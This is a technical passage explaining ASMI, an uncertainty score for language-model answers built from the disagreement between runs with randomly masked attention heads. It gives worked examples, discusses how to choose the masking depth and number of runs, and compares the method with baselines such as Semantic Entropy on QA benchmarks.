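For one token of the answer, let p_s be the distribution from run s, S the number of runs, and p̄ the average of the S distributions. With H for entropy, the mutual information is

MI = H(p̄) − (1/S) Σ H(p_s).

*BatchBALD* (2019), a paper on active learning, explains that MI is large only if the first term is high and the second is low. This happens when each run is fairly certain but the runs favour different tokens.

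Suppose there are four runs and only two candidate words, "hallway" and "bathroom". If every run gives each word a probability of 0.5, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy when using the natural logarithm), and so does each run, so MI is 0.

Now suppose three runs strongly favour "hallway" and the fourth favours "bathroom".

| | "hallway" | "bathroom" | Entropy | Divergence from the average |
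|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs 1 to 3, each | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.236 |
| Run 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 1.152 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.755 | 0.245 | 0.557 | |

The average entropy of the four runs is 0.092, so MI is 0.557 − 0.092, or about 0.47 nats. The averaged prediction is less spread out than in the first case, but the runs disagree much more.

The last column of the table belongs to a second formula for the same quantity:

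MI = (1/S) Σ KL(p_s ‖ p̄), where KL(p_s ‖ p̄) = Σ p_s(i) ln[p_s(i)/p̄(i)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far a run's distribution is from the average and is 0 only if the two are identical. The formulas agree because the logarithm of the ratio equals ln p_s(i) − ln p̄(i). Weighted by p_s(i) and summed over tokens, the first term gives −H(p_s) for each run. The second term, weighted and summed the same way, gives H(p̄) when averaged over the runs, because the average of p_s(i) is p̄(i). In the example, the average divergence is (3 × 0.236 + 1.152)/4, again about 0.47.

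The second formula is useful because it splits the disagreement by run. Run 4 accounts for 62% of the total. Since the program records which heads each run masked, an experimenter can estimate how much a particular head matters by comparing the divergences of runs that masked it with those of runs that didn't.

MI is highest when every run is certain of a different token, as *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) shows for versions of a classifier. The average entropy is then 0, so MI equals the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the logarithm of the number of tokens. This maximum is 0.69 nats for two tokens and 3.69 for 40. Real values are usually far lower, and the mean on BabiQA with Qwen3-8B was 0.025 nats. If 39 of 40 runs were certain of one word and the other run was certain of a different one, MI would be 0.12 nats, so a single changed run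 can stand out.

### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

The exact formula uses a probability for every token in the vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens and 40 runs, that makes six million probabilities for each token of the answer, so Kim and colleagues use an approximation. They take the 64 most likely tokens from each run and combine the 40 lists into one. For every token on the combined list, they keep its probability in every run, including runs where it was not among the top 64. They then add up the remaining probability in each run and treat the total as the probability of one extra token.

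The shortcut works well if the bucket contains little probability. Kim and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-4B. Where the runs barely disagreed, the most likely token held over 99% of the probability. Tokens with the most disagreement are harder because their probability is spread over more candidates. For the 10% of tokens with the highest MI, the table shows how much probability a run's most likely tokens held on average.

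| Test set | 8 tokens | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 85.1% | 90.3% | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| SQuAD | 95.5% | 97.2% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| BabiQA | 95.0% | 96.6% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| TriviaQA (closed-book) | 55.6% | 63.3% | 77.3% | 83.3% |

A supplied text limits the plausible answers, so a short list of tokens covers nearly all of them. Many names remain possible when the model has to recall one without a text. At TriviaQA's most uncertain tokens, even a list of 256 covered only 88.5% of the probability.

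Merging tokens into a bucket can lower MI but never raise it. Suppose half the runs put 5% of their probability on one rare name and the other half put 5% on another. The bucket holds 5% in every run, so this disagreement disappears.

Kim and colleagues put the possible error in either entropy at about 0.14 nats for CoQA, the worst of the context-based datasets. They calculate this as −0.045 × ln 0.045, where 0.045 is the probability in the bucket of tokens outside the top 64. But this is the entropy the bucket contributes as a single token, which the shortcut already includes. The shortcut omits the entropy from the spread of probability among the tokens inside the bucket, which can be larger.

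With 40 runs, grouping tokens into the bucket can lower MI by at most ln 40 (3.69 nats) times the average probability in the bucket. For the high-MI tokens, the average loss is at most 0.17 nats on CoQA and 0.84 on TriviaQA. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because it would reach the limit only if no two runs put leftover probability on the same token.

The team also tested the shortcut by rescoring the TriviaQA answers with 256 tokens per run and the same masks. Coverage over all tokens, certain and uncertain, rose to 97%, but the ranking got slightly worse, with Sem-ASMI's PRR falling by 0.018 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.031). The missing tokens therefore do not explain the method's weakness on closed-book questions.

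### Discounting disagreement about wording

MI treats every pair of different tokens as equally different, so a disagreement between masked runs over "sleep" and "sleeping" counts as much as one over "hallway" and "bathroom". Whether this is appropriate depends on how outcomes are defined. Liang and colleagues point out that two wordings of the same answer are separate outcomes if the outcomes are texts, but a single outcome if they are meanings.

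Sem-ASMI moves towards the second view by giving each pair of tokens a similarity between 0 and 1. The model's output matrix has a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, which it uses to turn the final vector into a score for that token. The similarity G(i, j) is the cosine of the angle between the rows for tokens i and j, with negative values set to 0. Identical tokens have a similarity of 1. For two runs m and n, the agreement is

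A(m, n) = Σ_i Σ_j p_m(i) G(i, j) p_n(j).

To interpret this, imagine drawing one token at random from each run's distribution. A(m, n) is the expected similarity of the two tokens. (The program uses each run's 64 likeliest tokens for this, rescaled so that their probabilities add up to 1.) The agreement A for a position in the answer is the average over all pairs of different runs, and the Sem-ASMI score of the token is

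MI × (1 − A).

The four runs above form six pairs. In three of them, both runs favour "hallway", and the chance of drawing the same word twice is 0.99² + 0.01², or 0.980. The other three pairs include run 4, and the chance of a match is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.059. If the two words are unrelated, only matches count as agreement, so A is the average of 0.980 and 0.059, which is 0.52. The token score is then 0.465 × (1 − 0.52), or about 0.22.

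If the words have a similarity of 0.8, a mismatch counts as 0.8 of a match. This raises A to 0.904 and lowers the score to about 0.04, a fifth of its previous value, even though the runs disagree as much as before.

This is the intended result for "sleep" and "sleeping". But two words can have similar rows in the output matrix because they appear in similar contexts, even when they mean different things. The names of two rooms fit into many of the same sentences, as do two years or two football teams. If "hallway" and "bathroom" had a similarity of 0.8, Sem-ASMI would discount a real disagreement about where John is as heavily as a difference in wording.

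### The weight also rises with ordinary spread

The weight 1 − A depends on more than meaning. Suppose all the runs give the same distribution p and all the tokens are unrelated. Every term with two different tokens then drops out of the formula for A, which leaves

1 − A = 1 − Σ p(i)².

This is the chance that two random draws from p give different tokens, a common measure of how spread out a distribution is. It equals 0.5 for an even split between two tokens and 0.02 for a split of 99 to 1. If the runs are identical, the final score is still 0 because MI is 0. When they disagree, the same amount of disagreement raises the score more at a token where the model was already undecided.

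For example, suppose two of four runs give (0.6, 0.4) and the other two give (0.4, 0.6). MI is 0.020, the weight is 0.51, and the score is 0.010. If instead two runs give (0.99, 0.01) and two give (0.91, 0.09), MI is almost the same, at 0.019, but the weight is only 0.10, so the score falls to 0.002. A confident token with mild fragility therefore gets about a fifth of the score of an undecided token with nearly the same MI. This works against the purpose of ASMI, which is to find fragility in tokens that the model predicts confidently. A confident token that flips completely in some runs still scores highly.

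When Sem-ASMI ranks answers better than plain ASMI, it may be because it discounts differences in wording or because it adds information about ordinary spread. In a test that bears on this, Kim and colleagues removed from the Sem-ASMI score everything that a linear combination of the two entropies in MI could predict. Because MI is the difference between those entropies, this removes plain disagreement and leaves what the weight adds. The remainder detected errors with an AUROC of 0.603 on BabiQA (95% confidence interval 0.565 to 0.641) and 0.513 on CoQA (0.465 to 0.562), where 0.5 is chance.

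This pattern is odd if the weight works mainly by discounting differences in wording. BabiQA's answers are single room names copied from the story, so their wording should vary little, yet BabiQA is the set where the weight adds information. Ordinary spread seems at least as likely an explanation for that result. On CoQA, where wording varies more, Kim and colleagues conclude that the weight improves the ranking by discounting this variation and adds no separate signal of error.

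An experimenter could separate the two effects by recomputing the score with G set to 1 for pairs of identical tokens and 0 for all other pairs. This version ignores meaning but still responds to spread. If it ranked answers as well as the full Sem-ASMI, the similarities between words would add little.

### Letting sampled answers set the discount

When a question has many valid answers, a discount for similar words may also remove real uncertainty. Adapt-ASMI therefore adjusts the discount for each question by looking at how varied the model's answers are. The unmasked model writes ten further answers by random sampling. For each one, the program takes the vector of its last token at the middle layer, then calculates

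div = 1 − (average cosine similarity over the 45 pairs of vectors).

A logistic function turns this diversity into a gate α between 0 and 1, which multiplies the agreement:

α = 1/(1 + exp(−β(τ − div))), with τ = 0.3 and β = 10,

token score = MI × (1 − αA).

The gate is 0.5 when the diversity is 0.3. At a diversity of 0.1 it rises to 0.88, which keeps most of the discount. At 0.5 it falls to 0.12, which removes most of it. In the example with a similarity of 0.8, the token scores 0.09 when the diversity is 0.1 and 0.42 when it is 0.5. The team used the same τ and β for every model and dataset.

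The gate adds sample diversity to the score as a second kind of evidence. If two questions have the same MI and agreement, the one with more varied samples always gets the higher score. In the example, diversity alone changes the score more than fourfold. Adapt-ASMI is therefore partly a sampling method like semantic entropy, and its results are weaker evidence about attention than those of plain ASMI. The gate also treats ten valid wordings the same as ten conflicting guesses if their vectors are equally far apart, so harmless variation in wording could be counted as uncertainty.

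Adapt-ASMI also needs ten sampled answers, whereas ASMI and Sem-ASMI need only the greedy one. Drawing the samples took 4.41 seconds per CoQA question on Qwen3-4B, compared with 2.21 seconds for the forty masked runs. The team already had the samples for its comparison because the competing methods needed them. Someone who would not otherwise draw samples has to decide whether the gate is worth the extra time, since it raised PRR by at most about 0.02 over Sem-ASMI.

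### From token scores to an answer score

All three variants average the token scores over the answer. Averaging removes the direct effect of answer length, which *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls a fundamental problem of scoring whole sequences. However, it can hide one fragile token among many stable ones. The table compares four ways of combining token scores, using invented answers.

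| Answer | Mean | Mean of the top quarter | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens: one scores 0.22, the rest 0 | 0.055 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 20 tokens: one scores 0.22, the rest 0 | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 20 tokens: all score 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 60 tokens: all score 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The mean barely separates the second answer from the third, although only the second has a token that changes completely in some runs. The maximum separates them clearly. The sum ranks the last answer as by far the most uncertain just because it is long.

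*Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this dilution in a different kind of score, which measures the spread of a model's internal vectors. In the false statement that Praia is a city in Portugal, the score jumps at "Portugal", but averaging over the sentence obscures the jump. The paper's solution is to train a small network on the whole series of token scores, which keeps their order and position. Unlike ASMI, this requires answers labelled right or wrong.

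Kim and colleagues looked for dilution on SQuAD, where answers are longest. They measured how well Sem-ASMI detects Qwen3-4B's errors after removing what the sequence probability and ordinary entropy already predict. The AUROC was 0.550 with the mean, 0.594 with the mean of the top quarter and 0.613 with the maximum. Dilution would produce this pattern, but all three figures come from one set of random masks. With another set the mean gave 0.501, a drop of 0.049, which is nearly as large as the gain of 0.063 from using the maximum. It would take several sets of masks to show that the maximum is better.

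Taking the extreme value is an established idea. *Confidence, Not Perplexity* (2025) uses the lowest token confidence as a "weakest link" detector and recommends it for spotting factual errors. But one harmless token can decide the result. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) warns that a single unusual word can lower a probability-based score even when the model is sure of everything after it. MI is less vulnerable, because an unusual word produces no disagreement between masked runs if its probability is 0.25 in all of them and the rest of the distribution also stays the same. The maximum MI still tends to rise with the length of the answer, because each token's MI is a noisy estimate from random masks, and the highest of sixty such estimates tends to be larger than the highest of four.

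Zhang and colleagues justify TokUR's use of the sum by proving that its average over randomly sampled answers equals the uncertainty about the question as a whole. The proof also assumes that the program draws new weight noise for every token. ASMI meets neither condition, since it scores the greedy answer and keeps each mask for the whole text. Even when both conditions hold, a correct average does not guarantee that the sum can pick out wrong answers.

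Sums and products also make it hard to see why a score works. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) raises this problem with UQAC, a method that selects tokens from a reasoning answer and multiplies their probabilities. The product depends on the probabilities and on how many tokens are selected, so good results could come from either. The same doubt applies to a sum of MI values. A simple check would be to compare its results with those from the number of tokens alone.

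The average could also give more weight to important tokens. *Addressing Pitfalls* describes a method called TokenSAR, which removes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning of the text changes. In "The team was the Denver Broncos", this should give "Denver" far more weight than "the". An experimenter could apply the same weights to MI, but would have to run a model that compares meanings.

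No method of combining token scores can detect an error that doesn't affect any of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adding up token scores may miss a logical inconsistency that spans several tokens or steps. If an answer contradicts itself but every word is stable under masking, the mean, maximum and sum of its token scores will all be low.

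## Choosing the layer, the number of heads and the number of runs

To use ASMI on a new model, an experimenter has to choose the layer to mask, the mask rate p and the number of runs S. Kim and colleagues mask the layer about 60% of the way through every model, with a mask rate of 0.15 and 40 runs. They derived p and S from the requirements that the runs should mask every head at least once and that a single run should rarely mask too many heads. They chose the layer by comparing four depths.

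### How many runs it takes to mask every head

If no run masks a particular head, the score contains no information about how much the answer depends on it. Each run masks a given head with probability p, so the chance that all S runs miss it is (1 − p)^S. In a layer with H heads, the chance that the runs miss at least one of them is at most H(1 − p)^S. Keeping this below a small number δ requires

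S ≥ ln(H/δ) / −ln(1 − p).

For 32 heads and δ = 0.05, the numerator is ln 640, or 6.46. At p = 0.10 the denominator is 0.105, which gives 62 runs. At p = 0.15 it is 0.163, which gives 40 runs. The team's earlier setting of 16 runs at p = 0.10 would have missed about six of the 32 heads on average.

Masking each head once is not enough to measure its effect precisely. Forty runs mask each head six times on average, but they typically mask one or two heads no more than twice. The random error in the mutual information shrinks in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of runs, so halving the error from 40 runs takes 160.

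The requirement also ignores heads that matter only in combination. Suppose two heads both copy "hallway" and either is enough. Masking only one changes nothing, and the probability that a run masks both is just 0.15², or 0.0225. Kim and colleagues calculate that it would take about 410 runs to mask all 496 pairs at least once, which was beyond their computing budget. Forty runs miss about 200 of the pairs. An answer that rests on two such heads can therefore look stable or fragile depending partly on which masks the program drew.

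Covering every head takes many runs largely because each head is drawn independently. An experimenter could instead shuffle the 32 heads, split them into eight groups of four, and mask one group per run. Eight runs would mask every head exactly once, and 40 runs, with a new shuffle every eight, would mask every head five times. Each run would also mask the same number of heads. Many pairs of heads would still never be masked together, and only a direct comparison could show whether this method makes the score more stable.

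### How many heads a run can mask

The number of heads that a run masks follows a binomial distribution with mean Hp and variance Hp(1 − p). Kim and colleagues want it to stay at or below a quarter of the layer's heads in 95% of runs. With the usual normal approximation, this means

Hp + 1.645 √(Hp(1 − p)) ≤ H/4.

For 32 heads and p = 0.15, the left side is 8.1, slightly above the limit of 8. But under the exact binomial distribution, 95.9% of runs mask eight heads or fewer, so the team accepts 0.15. One or two of every 40 runs will still mask nine or more.

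A higher mask rate reduces the number of runs needed for coverage, so the highest p within the limit on masked heads requires the fewest runs. The table lists this p, rounded down to two decimals, for layers of different sizes, with δ still at 0.05.

| Units that can be masked separately | A quarter of them | Highest p | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 | 44 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.13 | 42 |
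| 32 | 8 | 0.15 | 40 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.17 | 39 |

With p kept at 0.15, a layer of 64 heads would require 45 runs. Each run would mask 9.6 heads on average, and only about 1% of runs would mask more than 16, so there is room to raise p. The proportion of masked heads varies less between runs when the layer has more heads.

H is the number of query heads, not the number of sets of keys and values that they share. The row for eight units applies only if you mask whole groups of heads together, such as the eight groups in Qwen3-8B.

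### Where the limit of a quarter comes from

The weakest part of this calculation is the limit of a quarter, which the team takes from the two pruning studies. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from all layers of a model, starting with the least important. Performance dropped sharply once they had removed more than 20% of the heads in a translation model and more than 40% in BERT. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder of a translation model with almost no loss, but they continued training during the pruning, so the remaining heads could adapt. ASMI removes heads at random from a single layer of a much larger model, without retraining, and neither study measured how many heads a model can lose under those conditions.

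Layers also differ greatly in how much removing heads from them hurts performance. When Michel and colleagues reduced one layer at a time to its single best head, the model still worked for most layers. But reducing one layer of the translation model lowered its translation score by 13.6 points, from a starting score of 36.

A more recent experiment suggests that the task matters as well. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), masking 50 random heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 5% of the total, lowered average accuracy on mathematics word problems in four languages from 60.7% to 42.0%. The average reading-comprehension score only fell from 31.7 to 30.2. In the same comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics accuracy fell from 24.7% to 13.1% and the reading score from 10.3 to 9.4. ASMI masks about a tenth as many heads, though all in one layer, so these figures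 do not directly give a safe mask rate. But they suggest that a rate suitable for short answers copied from a text may be too high for a chain of calculations.

### Where models copy from the text

The choice of layer determines which heads the method can test. Masking a layer near the output misses heads that copied the word in earlier layers, and after masking a layer near the input, later heads can still copy the word from the story. Kim and colleagues searched between 60% and 90% of the model's depth because earlier research had found that models transfer information from the context in the middle to later-middle layers.

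*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) shows why depth matters. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz asked models for the capital of Italy and replaced the internal vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" at different layers. The answer changed to Paris when they did this in the lower two thirds of the model, but remained Rome when they did it in the top third, because the relevant information from "Italy" had already reached the later tokens.

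However, the boundary varies between models. On SQuAD, Llama-2-7B answered as well as usual when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz skipped all attention from about layer 27 of 32 onwards. Mistral-7B did not reach its normal performance under the same treatment. The ASMI team tested its method on both models, among others.

The evidence for Qwen3-8B, another of those models, is more detailed. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, gave it prompts that mention a name and then ask for it. They let only a window of eight to twelve consecutive layers attend to the name. Windows in the first half of the 36 layers never produced the right name. In the second half, success was high around layer 20, dropped near layer 24 and rose again towards the end. When they instead blocked each window from attending to the name, they found the same two important groups of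 layers with a weaker region between them.

Earlier layers still contribute to copying. When He and colleagues prevented the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, the model gave a different form of the name almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell". In the two types of prompt most affected, restoring this attention in layers 5 and 6 alone reversed much of the effect. Masking at 60% depth cannot test whether an answer depends on heads in such early layers.

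Results from other models are less uniform. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) finds that heads which retrieve information from context are concentrated in late layers in the Qwen3 family and Gemma-3-27B, but more spread out in Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing one of the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B severely damaged its ability to look up a value in a list, while removing any single later layer had almost no effect. Later layers may still play a part in the lookup, since several of them may be able to do the same job, but masking only one of them may have little effect on the answer.

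Whole attention layers can be dispensable too. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) ranks the 32 attention layers of Mistral-7B by how readily they can be dropped, and layers 25, 26 and 27 come first (counting from 0). At 60% depth, ASMI masks layer 19, which ranks thirteenth. Masking a quarter of the heads in a dispensable layer is unlikely to break the model, but it may also produce little disagreement to measure between runs.

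### What the depth comparison found

Kim and colleagues ran the method at depths of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on four models and four datasets. The last row of the table gives their average PRR over all sixteen combinations. The other rows average their published results for Adapt-ASMI over the four datasets.

| Model | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
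| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| All four | 0.600 | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.586 |

The best and worst depths differ by only 0.023 overall. For Llama-2-7B, 60% is the worst of the four depths, although the loss is only about 0.02. Part of that loss comes from BabiQA, where masking barely affects this model, and part from SQuAD, where more than a quarter of its answers were blank. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that Llama-2-7B can do without attention in its last few layers on SQuAD, so it is surprising that plain ASMI did better on that dataset at 90% depth (0.70) than at 60% (0.62). Evidently, whether a model needs a layer to answer correctly doesn't reliably predict whether masking that layer will rank its answers well.

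The overall average includes TriviaQA, the closed-book set on which the team expected the method to fail. Without it, the averages are 0.57, 0.55, 0.54 and 0.55, which slightly strengthens the case for 60%. The 60% setting was best or tied for best in eight of the twelve context-based combinations.

To check that the choice did not depend on a few questions, the team split the data in half at random 1,000 times, keeping questions about the same story or passage together. Each time, they picked the best depth on one half and tested it on the other. They picked 60% in 99.3% of the splits and 70% in the rest, and the average loss from the choice was 0.0001 PRR. This shows that the choice is stable for these models and datasets, but not that 60% will work well for a new model, because both halves of every split contained the same four models.

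The best depth, 60%, was the shallowest one tried, so an even shallower one might be better. The team also chose 60% on the same benchmarks they used to compare ASMI with other methods. This favours ASMI, but probably only a little, because they chose one depth for all sixteen combinations and the four options gave similar results.

*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) gives some independent reason to try lower depths. It uses measurements of attention heads to predict whether answers are right. The layers that contributed most had an average depth of 46% to 57% in Qwen3-8B and 33% to 47% in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the dataset. An average near 50% is weak evidence, because layers spread evenly through the model would give the same figure. The method also measures the heads without masking them. Still, these results make 40% and 50% obvious depths to test.

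### The dip on BabiQA

Averages over datasets hide one large failure. The table shows PRR on BabiQA for the two Qwen models.

| Model and score | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ASMI | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, Sem-ASMI | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B, ASMI | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sem-ASMI | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

For Qwen3-8B, plain ASMI falls from 0.78 to 0.48 between 70% and 80%, then recovers at 90%. The standard errors are 0.03 to 0.04, so the choice of test questions can't explain the drop.

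Kim and colleagues attribute the dip to the task. A BabiQA answer is one room name, so the score depends almost entirely on one token, whereas averaging over a longer answer would reduce the effect of a bad layer. The model also solves the task by copying one word from one place, so a layer may be closely involved in that step or not involved at all. This explains why depth could matter so much on BabiQA, but not why the dip appears at 80%. The uneven pattern that He and colleagues found in the same model fits the general idea, but their windows of eight or more layers are too wide to identify a single bad layer.

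The team also suggests that much of the extra disagreement at 80% is about wording, because Sem-ASMI reduces the dip. Sem-ASMI does reduce it for Qwen3-8B, but for Qwen3-4B it only raises PRR from 0.33 to 0.38. One-word answers also leave little room for differences in wording. Masking each layer between 70% and 90% separately would show whether the dip comes from one layer or a whole region.

### What the runs cost

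All the runs share the layers below the masked one, so the cost of scoring an answer is

C_pre + S × C_suf,

where C_pre is the cost of the shared layers and C_suf the cost of the masked layer and everything above it. If all layers cost the same, 40 runs at 60% depth cost about 16 times as much as one unmasked pass in a 36-layer model, as noted earlier, and about 17 times as much in a 32-layer one.

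The amount of computation depends heavily on the layer's depth. In a 36-layer model, the factor is about 5 at 90% depth, 13 at 70%, 21 at 50% and 25 at 40%. If a shallower layer ranks answers only slightly better, the improvement may not justify the extra computation.

The running time rises by much less than a factor of 16. A model writes an answer one token at a time, but it can score all the tokens of a finished answer at once, and the program can process the 40 masked runs as a batch. Kim and colleagues timed 200 questions from each of two datasets with Qwen3-4B on part of an H100 graphics processor. The table gives the median time per question in seconds, including the time to write the answer.

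| Method | CoQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 4.14 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 8.73 | 2.16 |
| Sem-ASMI, 40 runs | 6.35 | 2.48 |
| Adapt-ASMI, 40 runs and 10 samples | 10.77 | 3.76 |

Sem-ASMI takes 27% less time than semantic entropy on CoQA but 15% more on SQuAD. The team links the difference to input length, as the median input has 490 tokens in CoQA and 183 in SQuAD.

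Sem-ASMI's speed advantage over semantic entropy on CoQA depends on batching. The masked runs take 2.21 seconds when processed together and 5.17 seconds when processed one after another. Without batching, Sem-ASMI would need about 9.3 seconds in total and would be slower than semantic entropy on both datasets. Batching saves less on SQuAD, where it reduces the scoring time from 2.34 to 1.74 seconds. All the methods had peak memory use between 8.3 and 9.3 GB, so memory was not a problem at this model size.

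### How much the score changes with new masks

The masks are random, so an answer's score changes slightly when the masks are redrawn. Kim and colleagues measured this variation on 500 CoQA questions by scoring the same answers with five separate sets of 40 masks. For the sampling methods, they drew five separate sets of ten samples per question. The table shows how much PRR varied and how closely two draws agreed on the order of the questions (1 means the same order).

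| Method | Standard deviation of PRR | Rank correlation between draws |
|---|---|---|
| Sem-ASMI | 0.004 | 0.98 |
| Adapt-ASMI | 0.006 | 0.98 |
| ASMI | 0.011 | 0.96 |
| SAR | 0.014 | 0.92 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.014 | 0.95 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.020 | 0.94 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.041 | 0.81 |

The bottom four methods all use sampled answers. The ASMI variants vary less than any of them, but a standard deviation estimated from only five values is very imprecise. If the values are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the gap between plain ASMI (0.011) and SAR (0.014) is little evidence of a real difference.

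The comparison also gives ASMI 40 random draws per question and the sampling methods only ten. If their random error also shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, 40 samples would reduce the figure for semantic entropy from 0.020 to about 0.010, close to that of plain ASMI, though drawing them would take longer. The result does support the claim that 40 masked runs are enough to give a steady ranking on CoQA.

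Results that are steady on CoQA may not be steady on other datasets, and small effects can still depend on the choice of masks. Two sets of masks led to different error-detection results on SQuAD, even though their scores correlated at 0.95.

### A procedure for a new model

The following steps set p, depth and S, in that order. They require a development set, meaning questions with known answers that the experimenter will not use in the final test.

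1. Find the number of query heads per layer in the model's configuration file. Take p and S from the table of layer sizes above, for example 0.15 and 40 for 32 heads.
2. Check that the masked model still works. At a depth of 60%, draw several masks, let the masked model answer a few hundred development questions, and compare its accuracy with that of the unmasked model. If accuracy falls clearly, lower p and recalculate S. At p = 0.10, a layer of 32 heads needs 62 runs.
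3. Score the development answers at depths from 30% to 90% in steps of 10 points, and compute PRR at each depth. Repeat the accuracy check at any depth that looks promising, because layers differ in how much masking they tolerate.
4. Test the layers directly above and below the best one. If PRR drops sharply at either of them, choose a depth where neighbouring layers give similar results. Where two depths are about equally good, take the deeper one, which costs less.
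5. Draw five new sets of masks at the chosen depth and compare the rankings. If the rank correlation is well below the 0.96 to 0.98 that the team found on CoQA, increase S. Four times as many runs should halve the random error.
6. Fix all the settings, including the random seed that generates the masks, before scoring the test set.

A development set of 1,000 questions is large enough to detect a failure like the one on BabiQA, but not to choose between depths whose scores differ by only 0.01 or 0.02. BabiQA has about that many questions, and the standard errors there are 0.03 to 0.05 for the ASMI variants. Without labelled questions, a depth of 60% is a reasonable default for a model similar to the four that the team tested. The experimenter should then at least check that masking changes some of the model's predictions.

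## Testing the score against wrong answers

Once the settings are fixed, the experimenter can test whether the score ranks wrong answers above right ones. PRR values from different datasets are not comparable, so the experimenter has to compute several scores for the same answers and compare their PRR values, starting with the scores that need no extra computation.

### Fixed answers and an automatic judge

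The unmasked model answers each question once, using greedy decoding, and every method scores that answer. Sampling methods draw further answers, but only to compute a score for the greedy one. If each method scored its own answers, one method could appear better merely because its errors were easier to find.

Kim and colleagues ran this procedure on about 8,000 questions from CoQA, 5,000 from SQuAD and 1,000 from BabiQA. They used four base models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B), which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They avoided instruction-tuned models because that training changes how heads specialise, which would have complicated their analysis of individual heads. The results therefore do not show how well ASMI works on the chat models that most people use.

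AlignScore, a trained model, compares each answer with the reference, and its score determines which answers count as wrong. With this method, "the Broncos" should count as correct where the reference is "Denver Broncos", although an exact string match would reject it. Qwen3-4B's answers had an average AlignScore of 0.78 on CoQA, 0.87 on SQuAD and 0.71 on BabiQA.

Like any trained model, AlignScore makes mistakes, and these can make an uncertainty score look better than it is. Suppose it grades some correct answers as wrong because of their unusual wording. If masked runs also disagree more about unusual wording, the uncertainty score will seem to detect errors that do not exist. The threshold of 0.5 is also a weakness, because an answer graded 0.49 counts as wrong and one graded 0.51 as right. This affects error counts and AUROC but not the team's PRR values, which use the graded score.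 AlignScore is easy to check on BabiQA, where each answer is one room name and an exact comparison works. On the other datasets, someone should read a random sample of a few hundred answers and count how often AlignScore is wrong.

### Free scores and Semantic Entropy

MSP, perplexity and mean token entropy need only the probabilities computed as the model generated the answer. Perplexity is based on the average negative log-probability per token, so it does not penalise an answer just for being long. Mean token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged across the answer's tokens.

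An experimenter should compute all three, because the best one varies. For Llama-2-7B, MSP and perplexity have nearly the same PRR on CoQA (0.53 and 0.52), but on SQuAD MSP scores 0.18 and perplexity scores 0.73. A new method that beats MSP on SQuAD may do so only because it handles answer length better.

Semantic Entropy is the standard baseline among methods that sample answers. It measures the entropy over groups of sampled answers with the same meaning. Kim and colleagues use a second model to sort ten answers per question into groups. If seven answers name the Denver Broncos and three name the Carolina Panthers, and each answer counts equally, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten name the Broncos in different words, the entropy is 0.

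This works only if the model's wrong answers vary. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) tested it on six instruction-tuned models and separated errors caused by missing knowledge from errors that conflict with a supplied text. Semantic Entropy was the best method for the first kind, including questions about things that do not exist, but it did poorly on the second. On self-contradictory passages, its AUROC with Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.469, slightly worse than chance, and perplexity was at chance with 0.504. Hajji and colleagues suggest that the model gives the same kind of wrong answer to such passages each time, which leaves no variation to measure.

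RAUQ, which is computed from attention weights, reached 0.709 on the same passages. The comparison somewhat favours RAUQ because Hajji and colleagues tuned its main setting on benchmarks that included this one, but tuning one setting is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.24. CoQA, SQuAD and BabiQA supply texts that contain the answer, so the ASMI results do not show whether head masking would detect errors caused by contradictory passages.

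### RAUQ and other passive attention scores

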